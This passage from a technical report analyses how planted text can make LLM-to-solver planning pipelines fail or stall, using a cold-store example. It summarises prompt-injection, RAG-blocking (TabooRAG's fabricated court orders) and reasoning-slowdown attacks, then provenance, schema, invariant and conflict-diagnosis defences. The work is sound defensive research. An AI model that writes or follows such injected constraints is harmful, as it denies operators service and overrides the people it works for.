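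Attacks work far less often when the attacker cannot practise on the target. Hofer and colleagues optimised strings of seemingly random characters against Qwen3-4B, then tried them on other companies' models. The strings worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Planted text developed directly against GPT-5 also failed completely in the travel-booking tasks, which the attacking model had not practised on. The haulage firm never sees the output of the cold store's model, so it would have to write its sentence largely without feedback. OpenAI has since released newer models, which these figures do not cover.

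The cold store attacker has an easier goal, however. The AgentDojo attacks have to make an agent do something unrelated to its task. Text that claimed authority and ordered the agent to drop its work often succeeded on Qwen3-4B but mostly failed on GPT-5. The injections that succeeded on GPT-5 fitted in with the user's request. A delivery notice saying that the site can draw no more than 40 kilowatt-hours because of maintenance would also fit in, since the model's job is to find such limits. Its success rate could be well above 4.7%.

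### Documents that stop a system from answering

Other researchers have used planted text to deny service in retrieval systems, which find documents relevant to a question and give them to a language model to answer from. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that adding a single "blocker" document can stop such a system from answering a chosen question.

The document begins with the question itself, which was enough to get it retrieved more than 97% of the time. The attacker finds the next 50 tokens (words or parts of words) by trial and error, testing different replacements for one token at a time and keeping whichever brings the system's response closest to a refusal. Across six open models, two collections of documents and two retrieval methods, the attack blocked 28% to 73% of the questions that the system could otherwise answer. Attack documents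 made for one of these models rarely worked on another, with success rates between 0% and 19%.

Newer models resist these documents better. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the 2024 method blocked only about 20% to 25% of questions on GPT-5.2. When a filter first screened new documents for injected instructions, the figure fell to 4.6% to 6.5%.

Li and colleagues then built TabooRAG, an attack that contains no instructions. It uses a plausible document to make the question look dangerous or legally restricted. For instance, if a user asks the system to identify someone, a fabricated court order protecting that person's identity may lead the model to refuse. The attacker develops the document on other models and needs no feedback from the target. On GPT-5.2, the attack blocked 68.5% to 94.5% of questions, depending on the question set. With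 the filter in place, it blocked an average of 62.1% across nine models, compared with 37.1% for the best earlier attack in each setting.

Removing specifics such as dates, files and events cut TabooRAG's success from 75% to 11% in a test that also screened documents for plausibility. This suggests that a false statement of fact could work better than a command against the cold store. A notice that cites a maintenance order, a date and a reference number makes the limit look legitimate, so the model may record it, and a filter that looks for instructions may not flag the notice.

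A single blocker document planted in a retrieval system works only some of the time, because the language model also draws on the other documents and may answer anyway. A solver must satisfy every hard constraint, so one injected constraint that contradicts the others is enough to make the problem infeasible.

Attackers may also prefer a failure that nobody notices. Because open refusals are easy to detect, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, developed documents that make a retrieval system give fluent answers with little useful content. Similarly, if a notice required at least 80 kilowatt-hours of cooling, the cold store's solver would return (50, 30), a valid plan that uses a third more energy than necessary. The solver would report the plan as "optimal", so an alarm that checks only for infeasibility would not go off.

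### Slowing the model instead of the solver

A pipeline can also miss its deadline because the language model takes too long. In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that shop online, handle email or operate a computer. A short planted text first gets the agent to open a web page that the attacker controls. The page contains a hard reasoning problem, along with instructions that stay in the agent's history and keep it reasoning at length on later steps. The agent eventually finishes its original task.

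When an agent running Llama 3.1 70B opened the page, the average shopping task took 325 seconds instead of 30. The agent produced 9.7 times as much reasoning text, and its accuracy stayed at about 95%. Results for GPT-OSS-120B, another open model, were similar.

Getting the agent to open the page was harder. The attackers succeeded in 89% to 95% of cases with full access to the model and in 39% to 58% without it. They measured the lower rates on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both old models by 2026. After opening the page, the agent also has to act on its contents, which happened in 82% of shopping tasks on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Multiplying that by the 58% success rate for opening the page gives a best-case overall success rate of about 48% on that model.

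Whether such a delay matters depends on the deadline. A cold store that plans once an hour can tolerate five extra minutes, but a robot that replans several times a second cannot. Li and colleagues count a task that fails early as a success for the defence, because their attacker wants the agent to keep consuming time and money. An attacker who uses a contradictory constraint, however, is trying to cause an early failure.

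In *SMTrap*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) slowed models with 9 × 9 Sudoku grids and "zebra" puzzles, in which the reader works out from clues who lives in which house and what belongs to whom. Their program changes the clues a little at a time and runs each version through Z3, a widely used logic solver. It keeps the versions that cause the most conflicts, which are dead ends where the solver has to go back and revise a choice. Every puzzle has exactly one solution.

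The attacker needs only tens of seconds on an ordinary computer to make a puzzle. Seven leading models produced an average of about 71,000 tokens on the Sudoku puzzles and 76,000 on the zebra puzzles. Average response times were around 20 minutes for the six models Yang and colleagues could time. The puzzles arrive as ordinary questions from a user, so this experiment does not show that a model would stop to solve one it found in a delivery notice, though OTora provides some evidence that agents do.

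The same puzzles are easy for a solver. In one set that Yang and colleagues tested on GPT-5.5, Z3 ran into an average of only 24 conflicts on the hard Sudoku puzzles and 43 on the hard zebra puzzles. When they gave GPT-5.5 a solver and told the model to use it, token use fell by 90% on average. In their attack prompt, they ask the model to solve the puzzle by hand because, on OpenAI's website, it could otherwise write a program to find the answer. Without that request, GPT-5.5 took 144 seconds on the hard Sudoku puzzles instead of 315.

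A problem that takes a language model a long time may therefore take a solver very little, and the reverse can also be true. A model can copy "run the compressors at exactly 101 kW" into a constraint in seconds, while a basic branch-and-bound solver with only 2 kW compressors to choose from might never finish. Designers therefore cannot use the model's speed to predict the solver's.

The delays also occur at different points in the pipeline. A five-minute limit on the solver doesn't stop a model from spending 20 minutes extracting the constraints, so the deadline has to cover both steps. Given enough time, a slowed model may still produce good output, as in OTora, where the agents completed their tasks correctly, but extra time can't resolve a contradiction between constraints.

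### The step nobody has measured

These experiments make the full attack plausible, but multiplying their success rates would not give a valid estimate of how often it would work. The experiments used different models and tasks, and none measured how often a language model turns a hostile sentence into a constraint.

The evidence on that step is mixed. Hofer and colleagues' results suggest that a strong model would ignore most planted instructions. But the workforce-scheduling system described earlier built correct models for 90% of its test problems, and a hostile sentence that looks like an ordinary requirement needs only the same kind of extraction to work. The 90% figure is probably the better guide when the sentence is well worded and the pipeline doesn't track who wrote what. If the pipeline labelled the sentence as coming from a haulage firm, the model might be less likely to accept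 it, or it might accept it because a haulier could reasonably be expected to have useful information about delivery times and loads.

There is little need for experiments to show that a solver can't find a solution when constraints directly contradict each other, because this follows mathematically. Experiments would be more useful for joint contradictions, where the attacker has to guess what other users have asked for, and for stalls, where the outcome depends on the solver.

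An end-to-end test would not be hard to build. Researchers could take an existing pipeline, plant sentences in some of the documents it reads, and vary the wording and the apparent sender. They could include honest mistakes for comparison, such as a cap with a missing digit. For each document, they would record whether the model extracted the constraint, what status the solver returned and how long the whole process took.

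They would also need to let the system continue after the solver reported a conflict. The published experiments stop before that point, typically when the solver fails, the model refuses to answer or the task ends. A real pipeline would have to continue somehow, and it might discard the hostile cap, the manager's request or a safety limit. No published result shows which of these it would discard, or how easily an attacker could influence the outcome.

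## Can hostile constraints be kept out before the solver runs?

If the cold store's software rejects a hostile constraint before the solver runs, it doesn't have to choose what to discard after a failure. The software can judge a constraint by its source, its form and size, or whether it is compatible with the fixed invariants. Designers can also stop the language model from writing constraints and let it set only a few numbers that can't make the problem infeasible.

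### Recording where a constraint came from

A provenance label records which source a constraint came from and what authority that source has. Designers can use these labels to write rules about who may set which constraints. In the cold store, the manager might be allowed to cap the cooling in either hour, while a haulage firm could state only when a lorry will arrive and how much extra cooling its load needs. The software would then reject p1 ≤ 20 if it came from a delivery notice, however convincing the notice was.

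Tracing a constraint back to a sentence is already practical. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that repairs optimisation models written by language models. It lists the requirements in the problem description, each with the passage it came from, and flags any constraint that no passage supports. In one test it raised accuracy from 44.8% to 64.9% and spoiled only 0.6% of the answers that were already correct. This would catch a cap that the language model had made up, but not the haulier's cap, because that sentence really is in the delivery notice. The label therefore also has to identify the sender, and the software should take that from the channel the message arrived through, since a sender can put a false name in the text.

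The label must then stay attached as the language model processes the text. CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, preserves it by splitting the work between two models (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A quarantined model reads the untrusted documents, but has no tools and can only return the values the program requests. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and who may read it. The interpreter checks those tags against the designers' policies before every tool call.

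An injection that reaches the quarantined model can therefore change a value but not the program. If the cold store's program extracts only an arrival time and a cooling load from a delivery notice, a sentence in the notice about a power cap has no effect. If the program also extracts caps, the hostile cap is labelled as coming from the notice, and a policy can reject it.

Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check the whole program before any tool runs. A value computed from several others gets the label of the least trusted one, so a cap calculated from the manager's figure and the haulier's arrival time would be labelled as the haulier's. The check is deliberately conservative about loops, so it can reject safe programs.

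*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate trust requirement for each argument of a tool call. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page may determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A solver could apply the same rule and let a delivery notice supply the cooling load but not the cap.

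Fan and colleagues tested their system on AgentDojo, the simulated workplaces that Hofer and colleagues also used. On the three strongest of five models, their system and CaMeL both blocked every attack. This is limited evidence of security, because only one to three of the 27 attack tasks succeeded on these models without any defence. Their system completed 38% to 46% of ordinary tasks and CaMeL 29% to 31%, compared with 46% to 60% for an agent with no defence. The gap between the two systems may depend on how Fan and colleagues set up CaMeL. They describe it as judging each call as a whole, whereas Nikolaou and colleagues describe policies that can inspect individual arguments.

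Labels are often wrong when software has to infer them. On 20 real tools, Fan and colleagues inferred a value's provenance correctly 77.4% of the time. A cold store with a few known mailboxes should do better, because it can label each document on arrival. But if the language model reads the manager's note and the delivery notices together, any of them could have influenced any constraint it extracts. A strict system would then label every constraint with every source, a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion. The software would treat the manager's cap as partly the haulier's and reject it. Extracting constraints from one document at a time avoids this but requires more calls to the model.

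An outsider can also influence a value without supplying any part of it. Suppose the program sets the first-hour cap to 20 kW by default and raises it to 50 kW if a notice confirms a delivery. A haulier who leaves out the confirmation keeps the cap at 20 kW, but that value is labelled trusted because it came from the designers' own program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which CaMeL misses this kind of influence because the program never takes the relevant branch. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, therefore requires the label to cover everything that influenced the choice of a value, and rejects a protected value if its provenance is unknown or ambiguous.

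Even a perfect label doesn't help if an authorised source gives a false figure. Suppose a haulier says its load will need q kilowatt-hours of extra cooling, so the plan must satisfy p1 + p2 ≥ 60 + q. The manager's 30 kW cap limits the plant to 80 kilowatt-hours, so a false declaration of q = 25 raises the requirement to 85 and makes the problem infeasible without breaking any rule about sources.

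### Forged and compromised sources

A rule that trusts the manager works only if the software can reliably recognise the manager. If it relies on the sender's address, anyone who can forge that address gets the manager's authority. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documents could justify giving a source more trust. A signature would stop a haulier from posing as the manager, but it would not stop an attacker who had taken over the manager's account, because the attacker's messages would carry a valid signature.

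The designs above do not try to solve this. Nikolaou and colleagues assume the user's request and the output of some tools are trustworthy, and Santos-Grueiro assumes trusted tools, policies and approval records. An honest manager can also pass on a hostile constraint by retyping a haulier's sentence into a note. Software could have kept the sentence's original label when copying it, but retyping removes the label.

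Designers should therefore limit what even the most trusted source can do. The manager needs to be able to cap the second hour at 30 kW, but probably never needs to cap it at 5 kW through a note. Applying the same numerical checks to every source barely restricts the manager and limits the damage from a stolen password.

### Types and ranges

A typed schema limits which fields a constraint may have and what kind of value each can hold. One example is the template "power in hour t is at most c", where t must be 1 or 2 and c must be a number of kilowatts.

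*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tests how well data types alone can protect against prompt injection. Like CaMeL, its design separates a model that reads untrusted text from one that acts. Only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list can pass between them, because none of these can hold an instruction. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack and the share of attacks that succeeded.

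| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks successful, undefended | Attacks successful, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The bug-fixing agent lost the most because bug reports contain explanations that numbers and fixed choices cannot express. Constraints are mostly numbers already, so a solver pipeline would probably lose less. But Jacob and colleagues exclude attacks that supply false values, and a hostile cap is a false value that fits the schema, since a cap of 20 is valid whether the manager or an attacker wrote it.

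Their shopping agent has some protection against false values. It turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10 and uses the medians, so one hostile review among many makes little difference. A solver, however, must satisfy every constraint. If ten documents cap the same hour, only the lowest cap matters, and a single hostile document can set it.

Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in defences that check an agent's actions. Two of the strongest almost eliminated attacks that made the agent call an unauthorised tool, but did little better than no defence when the planted text changed a parameter, such as an account number, in a call the user had asked for.

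Range checks can stop some of these values. Each hour must supply at least 10 kilowatt-hours, so the designers can reject any hourly cap below 10, which would catch a cap of 30 that the language model had misread as 3. The plant can deliver 100 kilowatt-hours in total and the existing goods need 60, so they can also limit the declared load, q, to 40. Neither limit stops p1 ≤ 20 or q = 25, which are harmful only in combination with the manager's cap.

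### Checking each constraint against the invariants

Hand-calculated ranges work for simple fields. For other constraints, the software can add the new constraint to the fixed invariants and use the solver to check whether any plan satisfies them all. No plan does with p1 + p2 ≤ 40, so the software rejects that constraint.

The check also catches contradictions that are hard to spot by eye. Suppose a notice limits spending to €60 when electricity costs €1 per kilowatt-hour in the first hour and €2 in the second. The constraint is p1 + 2p2 ≤ 60, and each number in it looks reasonable. But the cheapest valid plan at those prices, (50, 10), costs €70.

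The software would still accept p1 ≤ 20, because (20, 40) satisfies it and all the invariants. The manager's cap is not an invariant, so this check ignores it. An admission test, which includes every constraint accepted so far, would detect the conflict, but it could reject the manager's request if the hostile request arrived first.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested a similar check on commands for an electricity grid. The software first confirms that a command, such as opening a line or changing a generator's output, has the right format, then simulates it on a model of the grid. If the command would overload a line, cut off part of the network or break another limit, the software leaves the grid unchanged, lists the violated limits and alerts an operator or a separately certified controller.

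In 500 simulated attacks, a random program standing in for a compromised language model proposed 421 unsafe commands. The format check accepted all 421, a keyword filter accepted 210, and the simulation accepted none. The simulation's result shows only that the software worked as designed, because Rafy used the simulation's own grid model to decide which commands were unsafe. When the real loads differed from the model's by up to 20%, the simulation accepted 5.63% of unsafe commands. When the lines could carry 20% less than the model assumed, it accepted 30.09%.

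The cold store has the same weakness. If a fault has cut the plant's maximum output to 45 kW but the software still uses 50 kW, it will accept a second-hour cap of 12 kW, because running at 48 kW in the first hour and 12 kW in the second appears feasible. The plant can then deliver only 57 of the required 60 kWh.

Rafy also tested one command at a time, not sequences of commands that are each safe alone but harmful together. Constraints that contradict each other only in combination are therefore untested. His check took less than half a millisecond in 95% of cases, but it was solving a small linear problem. If a constraint involves many yes-or-no decisions, the check itself could stall, so it needs its own time limit.

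### Interfaces that cannot produce a contradiction

Software can screen constraints one at a time and still guarantee that they are compatible with each other. The designers choose one plan that satisfies the invariants, such as (30, 30), and the software accepts only constraints that this plan also satisfies. The problem stays feasible because the plan satisfies every accepted constraint.

With this rule, the manager's cap of 30 kW on the second hour passes and the haulier's p1 ≤ 20 does not. Two documents that each cap an hour at 25 kW both fail. The software never compares one message with another, so the order of arrival doesn't matter and an attacker can't get the manager's cap rejected by sending a conflicting one first.

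However, users can express fewer requirements. The manager could not cap the second hour at 25 kW, even though (35, 25) would be a good plan. Hauliers could not declare any extra load, because the reference plan (30, 30) delivers exactly 60 kilowatt-hours. Using (50, 30) instead would leave room for 20 kilowatt-hours of extra load, but nobody could then cap the first hour below its 50 kW maximum.

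The guarantee also depends on when a constraint arrives. If the plant runs at 10 kW in the first hour, it needs 50 kW in the second. A 30 kW cap added after the first hour then makes the problem infeasible, even though running at 30 kW in both hours would have satisfied the cap. An extra invariant requiring at least 30 kW in the first hour would prevent this.

Some designers don't let the language model write constraints at all. *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (Wadayama, 2026) uses a language model to help divide transmission power among eight radio channels. A fast optimiser maximises w1I1 + … + w8I8, where Ii is the amount of information channel i carries, up to 2 bits per symbol, and wi is that channel's weight. The language model reads the operator's policy and the state of the channels, and returns only the weights and a total power budget.

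The software then processes those numbers as follows:

1. It clips negative weights to zero and divides the rest by their sum. With three channels, for example, (−1, 1, 3) would become (0, 0.25, 0.75).
2. If every weight is zero, it gives all the channels equal weight.
3. It clamps the power budget to a range that the designers have set.
4. It moves only part of the way from the old settings to the new ones. In the experiments, it moved halfway.

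After each step, the optimiser adds up the power it has assigned. If the total exceeds the budget, it scales every channel down by the same proportion (projection). For example, if the allocation totals 50 units and the budget is 40, each channel loses a fifth of its power. Any allocation can be scaled down to fit a positive budget, so the problem always has a solution, whatever the language model returns. If the model doesn't return usable numbers, the optimiser keeps using the last valid settings.

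The system stays feasible partly because it doesn't enforce everything the operator asks for. One policy in Wadayama's experiments was to minimise power while keeping the total rate above 10 bits. The language model cut the power budget from 40 to about 18, and the rate settled near 10. But the optimiser had no constraint requiring 10 bits, so the rate could have fallen below that without an error if the channels had got worse. A hard constraint would have enforced the minimum, but it could have made the problem infeasible.

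A feasible problem doesn't guarantee service either. Another policy required the system to shut down the three weakest channels, and it did. An attacker who could edit the policy could shut down any channel, although Wadayama did not test hostile text. Gradual adjustment would delay such an attack only briefly. If the model kept outputting a budget of 10, the actual budget would fall from 40 to 25, then 17.5, then 13.75. The worst outcome depends mainly on the designers' lower limit for the budget.

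Vehicle controllers use similar interfaces. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the language model chooses whole-number weights for driving goals, and the software divides them by their average so that only their relative sizes matter. In *Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (2026), the model can also change velocity limits. Those limits are constraints, so designers have to choose their ranges as carefully as they do for the cold store's caps.

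Weights would be a poor substitute for the manager's cap. Suppose the cold store's solver minimises w1p1 + w2p2, and the language model responds to the manager's note by making w2 larger than w1. The solver would choose (50, 10), which cuts the second hour to 10 kW when the manager asked only for 30 kW or less. If a delivery notice then made w1 larger, the solver would switch to (10, 50), which exceeds the manager's limit, and still report an optimal plan. The attacker would have overridden the manager without causing an outage, so a weights-only system still needs rules about who may change which weight. Giving up extracted constraints can also hurt performance, as it did with Ismail and colleagues' robot arm.

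### When screening blocks a legitimate constraint

A filter that rejects legitimate constraints also denies service, and sometimes it does worse by letting the solver return an unworkable plan. If the electricity supplier really can deliver only 40 kilowatt-hours, the constraint p1 + p2 ≤ 40 is true, but the check against the invariants still rejects it. The solver then returns a plan for 60 kilowatt-hours, which the plant cannot carry out. The software should therefore report rejected constraints to someone who can find out whether they are true, as Rafy's system does with rejected commands.

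Few researchers measure how often such checks block legitimate actions. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) does so for a system that screens an agent's proposed actions before they run. The system reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 98.3% to 7.7%, but it also blocked 11.1% of legitimate actions. At that rate, a manager who sent one note a day would have one rejected about every nine days, though a cold store's rate could be very different.

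Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 prompt-injection defences and found that none was designed to protect availability. They also found that 34 could not handle tasks that depend on what the system reads, as the cold store's do. In their tests, one defence almost eliminated unauthorised tool calls, but the agent using it could complete less than 30% of its ordinary tasks.

Attackers can also cause false rejections deliberately. Eight of the 41 defences reject the model's entire input if they detect an injection anywhere in it. If the cold store's software reads a whole email thread at once, a haulier could reply to the manager's message with an obvious injection, and such a filter would discard the manager's cap along with the reply. The haulier could therefore choose a legitimate constraint to remove without getting any of their own past the filter. Screening each message separately would prevent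 this.

Using a language model as the filter adds further risks. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed that planted text can make such a filter reject harmless requests, and *From Shield to Target* (2026) showed that it can also make one reason at great length. The checks on labels, ranges and invariants can all run as ordinary code, which planted text cannot manipulate in these ways.

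## How does a solver identify the conflicting constraints, and what can it not tell?

Some hostile constraints will pass any screening loose enough to let legitimate ones through. The haulier's cap, p1 ≤ 20, passes because it causes a conflict only in combination with the manager's cap, p2 ≤ 30. When the solver receives both, it reports that the problem is infeasible, but that status doesn't show which constraints conflict. Staff could work this out on paper for a handful of limits, but a factory schedule can have thousands, so many solvers include tools that search for the conflict.

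### A proof by addition

Adding the two caps gives p1 + p2 ≤ 50, but cooling the goods requires p1 + p2 ≥ 60. Writing this requirement as −p1 − p2 ≤ −60 and adding it to the two caps gives a formal proof of infeasibility, because the left-hand sides cancel and leave 0 ≤ −10.

A solver can supply this proof as a list of multipliers, one for each constraint, known as a Farkas certificate. Here the multiplier is 1 for both caps and for the cooling requirement, and 0 for the plant's 50 kW limits, which the proof doesn't need. Farkas' lemma guarantees that every infeasible linear problem has such a certificate. Anyone can check it by multiplying and adding, without trusting the solver.

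The three constraints form an irreducible infeasible subset (IIS), a set of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together but can be if any one is removed. Any two of the three allow at least one valid plan. With the 50 kW limits added, the set would still be infeasible but no longer irreducible.

A certificate doesn't always pick out a single IIS. If a problem contains two conflicts, the average of their certificates is also a valid certificate, but it mixes the two. *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs* (Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter, 2002) cites a theorem by Gleeson and Ryan that identifies the certificates that do pick out a single IIS. If the constraints are written as Ax ≤ b, the lists of multipliers y that satisfy y ≥ 0, yA = 0 and yb = −1 form a polyhedron. Each corner of the polyhedron corresponds to exactly one IIS, which consists of the constraints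 whose multipliers are not zero. The cold store's polyhedron has one corner, with a multiplier of 0.1 for each of the three conflicting constraints. A solver can therefore find an IIS of a linear problem by solving only one more linear problem of similar size, as Gurobi's *IISMethod* explains.

### Finding the conflict by trial

Other methods need only a solver that can tell whether a set of constraints has a solution, so they also work on problems that are not linear. The simplest is the deletion filter, which Chinneck (2007), in *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization*, sets out as an algorithm:

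1. Start with an infeasible list of constraints.
2. Take one constraint off the list and test whether the others have a solution.
3. If they do, put the constraint back. If they don't, discard it permanently.
4. Repeat until every constraint has had one test. The constraints still on the list form an IIS.

The table shows a run on the cold store's problem. It leaves out the rule that power can't be negative, which isn't part of the conflict.

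| Constraint taken off | Do the others have a solution? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| p1 ≤ 50 | No | Discard |
| p2 ≤ 50 | No | Discard |
| p1 + p2 ≥ 60 | Yes, (0, 0) | Put back |
| p2 ≤ 30 | Yes, (20, 40) | Put back |
| p1 ≤ 20 | Yes, (30, 30) | Put back |

After five tests, only the cooling requirement and the two caps remain. For linear problems the tests are usually fast, because each differs only slightly from the one before and the solver can start from its previous answer. Chinneck reports that finding the IIS usually takes a small fraction of the time the solver took to detect the infeasibility.

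The additive method works in the opposite direction, starting with no constraints and adding them one at a time until the set becomes infeasible. The last constraint added must belong to an IIS, so the method keeps it and starts again to find the next member. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which documents an open-source solver, describes a new IIS finder that offers both methods.

An elastic filter gives every constraint its own slack, and the solver minimises the total violation. In the cold store that total is 10, and the solver might put all of it on the manager's cap by running the plant at 40 kW in the second hour. The filter then makes the manager's cap hard again and repeats the calculation, and the next violation might fall on the haulier's cap. With both caps hard, the violation can fall only on the cooling requirement. Once that is hard too, no solution remains and the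 filter stops. Each round violates at least one member of every IIS, so the filter finds small conflicts quickly. But its output can include parts of other conflicts, which the deletion filter then has to remove.

*QUICKXPLAIN* (Junker, 2004) speeds up the search by splitting the constraints in half. If one half is infeasible by itself, the method can ignore the other half after a single test. Finding a conflict of three constraints among 1,000 takes a few dozen tests, compared with 1,000 tests for the deletion filter. Users can also rank the constraints so that the explanation contains the ones they consider most important.

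### Conflicts in logic solvers

Solvers for yes-or-no logic can similarly return an unsatisfiable core, which is any subset of the constraints that has no solution. For example, a safety rule might require compressor A or compressor B to run when the manager has taken A out of service and a delivery notice contains a request to keep B off. These three constraints form a core because no choice satisfies them all. *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025) distinguishes a core from a minimal unsatisfiable subset, the logicians' term for an IIS. A core can include rules that have nothing to do with the conflict.

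*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) uses cores in a pipeline that resembles the cold store's. A language model answers several related questions about a case file, and software turns each answer into a logical commitment. After every answer, a solver checks whether the commitments are compatible with the file and with each other. If they aren't, the solver returns a core that lists only the conflicting answers, because the method treats the file's premises as fixed. The language model then gets a few attempts to repair the conflict. This raised the share of question sets with consistent answers from 56% to 94%. However, the conflicts were the model's own mistakes, not answers planted to mislead the repair.

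Designers can treat invariants as fixed in numerical solvers too. Gurobi's *How do I focus an IIS on actionable model elements* recommends forcing any constraint that users can't change into the IIS before the search begins. The search then has fewer constraints to test, and staff can concentrate on those they can act on, which in the cold store are the two caps. But the result may include forced constraints that aren't needed for the conflict, so staff can't assume that every invariant in the output is part of the problem.

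### Correction sets

A correction set is a set of constraints whose removal makes the problem feasible. A single IIS makes the problem infeasible, so a correction set must contain at least one constraint from every IIS.

Suppose the haulage firm sends a second notice that asks for at least 35 kW in the second hour, p2 ≥ 35. The problem now has two IISs. The new minimum conflicts directly with the manager's cap of 30 kW, and the original conflict between the two caps and the cooling requirement is still there. There are three ways to repair the problem without removing more than necessary:

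- remove the manager's cap;
- remove the haulier's minimum and the haulier's cap;
- remove the haulier's minimum and the cooling requirement.

*Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) states the general relationship between IISs and minimal correction sets. The minimal correction sets are exactly the sets of constraints that include at least one member of every IIS and would no longer do so if any constraint were removed. The same is true with the two terms swapped, so software that has a complete list of one can calculate the other.

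A single IIS is not enough to plan a repair. If staff see only the conflict over the second hour and delete the haulier's minimum, the solver will again report that the problem is infeasible. Chinneck describes the usual procedure as a cycle in which the user isolates an IIS, repairs it and checks whether another remains.

### A conflict without a culprit

The original conflict contains a safety invariant, a legitimate request and a hostile constraint. All three have the same multiplier in the Farkas certificate, and removing any one of them makes the problem feasible, so there is no mathematical reason to blame the haulier's cap rather than the manager's.

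Engineers who protect control systems against falsified sensor readings have a related problem, which they can sometimes solve. In *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014) search for the smallest set of compromised sensors that would explain the readings. If two thermometers in a room show 4°C and a third shows 12°C, and an attacker controls at most one, the third must be false. If there were only two thermometers and they disagreed, nobody could tell which to believe. Shoukry and colleagues point out that the true state cannot be recovered once at least half the sensors are under attack, because different states could then produce the same readings.

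The cold store has no such redundancy. Only the manager can say what the manager wants, and the note states this only once. Software could check a claim about the electricity supply against a meter or a notice from the supplier, but a request to stay below 20 kW in the first hour isn't a measurement, so the software has nothing to check it against.

### Framing a legitimate constraint

The haulier's second notice also changes which constraint looks responsible. All three looked equally responsible after the first notice, but now the manager's cap appears in both conflicts and is the only constraint whose removal fixes the problem by itself. A rule that blamed the constraint in the most conflicts would pick the cap, and so would a rule that removed as few constraints as possible. Chinneck's list of ways to find a small correction set includes a method based on how often constraints appear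 in IISs. This is reasonable for modelling mistakes, but here an attacker has created the extra conflict to influence the count.

An attacker may also be able to choose which conflict the staff see first, because a deletion filter returns only one, and which one depends on the order of its tests. Suppose the software keeps the invariants fixed and tests the extracted constraints in order of arrival, starting with the manager's cap. The filter retains that cap because removing it would resolve both conflicts. If the haulier's cap arrived next, the filter discards it, because the manager's cap and the haulier's minimum still contradict each other without it. The staff then see what looks like a minor disagreement over 5 kW in the second hour. If the haulier's minimum had arrived before the haulier's cap, they would have seen the shortage of cooling instead.

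### Too many conflicts to list

Listing every IIS would remove this dependence on order, but the list can be very long. Suppose the cold store plans 24 hours ahead and the goods need 720 kilowatt-hours over the day. One hostile document caps every hour at 29.5 kW, which allows at most 708 kilowatt-hours, and another caps every hour at 29.4 kW. Each IIS consists of the daily requirement and one cap for each hour, taken from either document, so the 48 caps produce 2^24 IISs, or nearly 17 million. Amaldi and colleagues note that the number of IISs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

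If the staff delete one cap from the reported IIS, the problem stays infeasible because the other document's cap on the same hour remains. The minimal correction sets are much easier to list in this case because there are only 25: the daily requirement alone, or both caps on any one of the 24 hours.

An attacker could reverse this by creating a separate conflict in each hour, for instance by pairing a maximum of 40 kW with a minimum of 45 kW. That gives only 24 IISs, but a repair can remove either constraint in each pair, so there are nearly 17 million minimal correction sets. The 2017 paper *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* reports that CAMUS, a program that lists all the correction sets before it looks for IISs, often got stuck at that first stage on the hardest problems. Another program, MARCO, returned at least some IISs for those problems, and a system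 with a deadline needs a method that gives partial results in this way.

Asking for the smallest IIS doesn't help much either. Amaldi and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding an IIS within any fixed multiple of the smallest size. Neither Gurobi nor SCIP is guaranteed to return the smallest one. The smallest conflict may also be a decoy, like the one between the manager's cap and the haulier's minimum.

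### When the diagnosis stalls

Diagnosis is much harder for problems with yes-or-no decisions. In the earlier example of 25 compressors that must supply exactly 25 kW, the fractional version has a solution, so no combination of the inequalities gives a false statement. *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (Chen, Constante-Flores and Li, 2023) notes that the argument from Farkas' lemma doesn't apply to such problems. According to the Fields Institute's *Can an infeasible MIP solve itself?*, software typically resorts to brute-force methods such as deletion filters.

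Each test in a deletion filter can then require a complete branch-and-bound search. Chinneck warns that some of these searches may never finish. If a test exceeds its limit, he recommends keeping the constraint being tested and labelling it dubious. The final set is still infeasible, but it may contain constraints that aren't needed to make it infeasible.

The time this takes is hard to predict. An example in Gurobi's *IIS Logging* took about 130 seconds to find an IIS of 102 constraints, after early estimates of around 50. A Gurobi (2020) presentation on its IIS methods explained that one approach has to solve an integer problem for every member of the IIS it finds, so large conflicts take longer. An attacker who spreads a contradiction over many constraints therefore makes it harder to notice and slower to diagnose.

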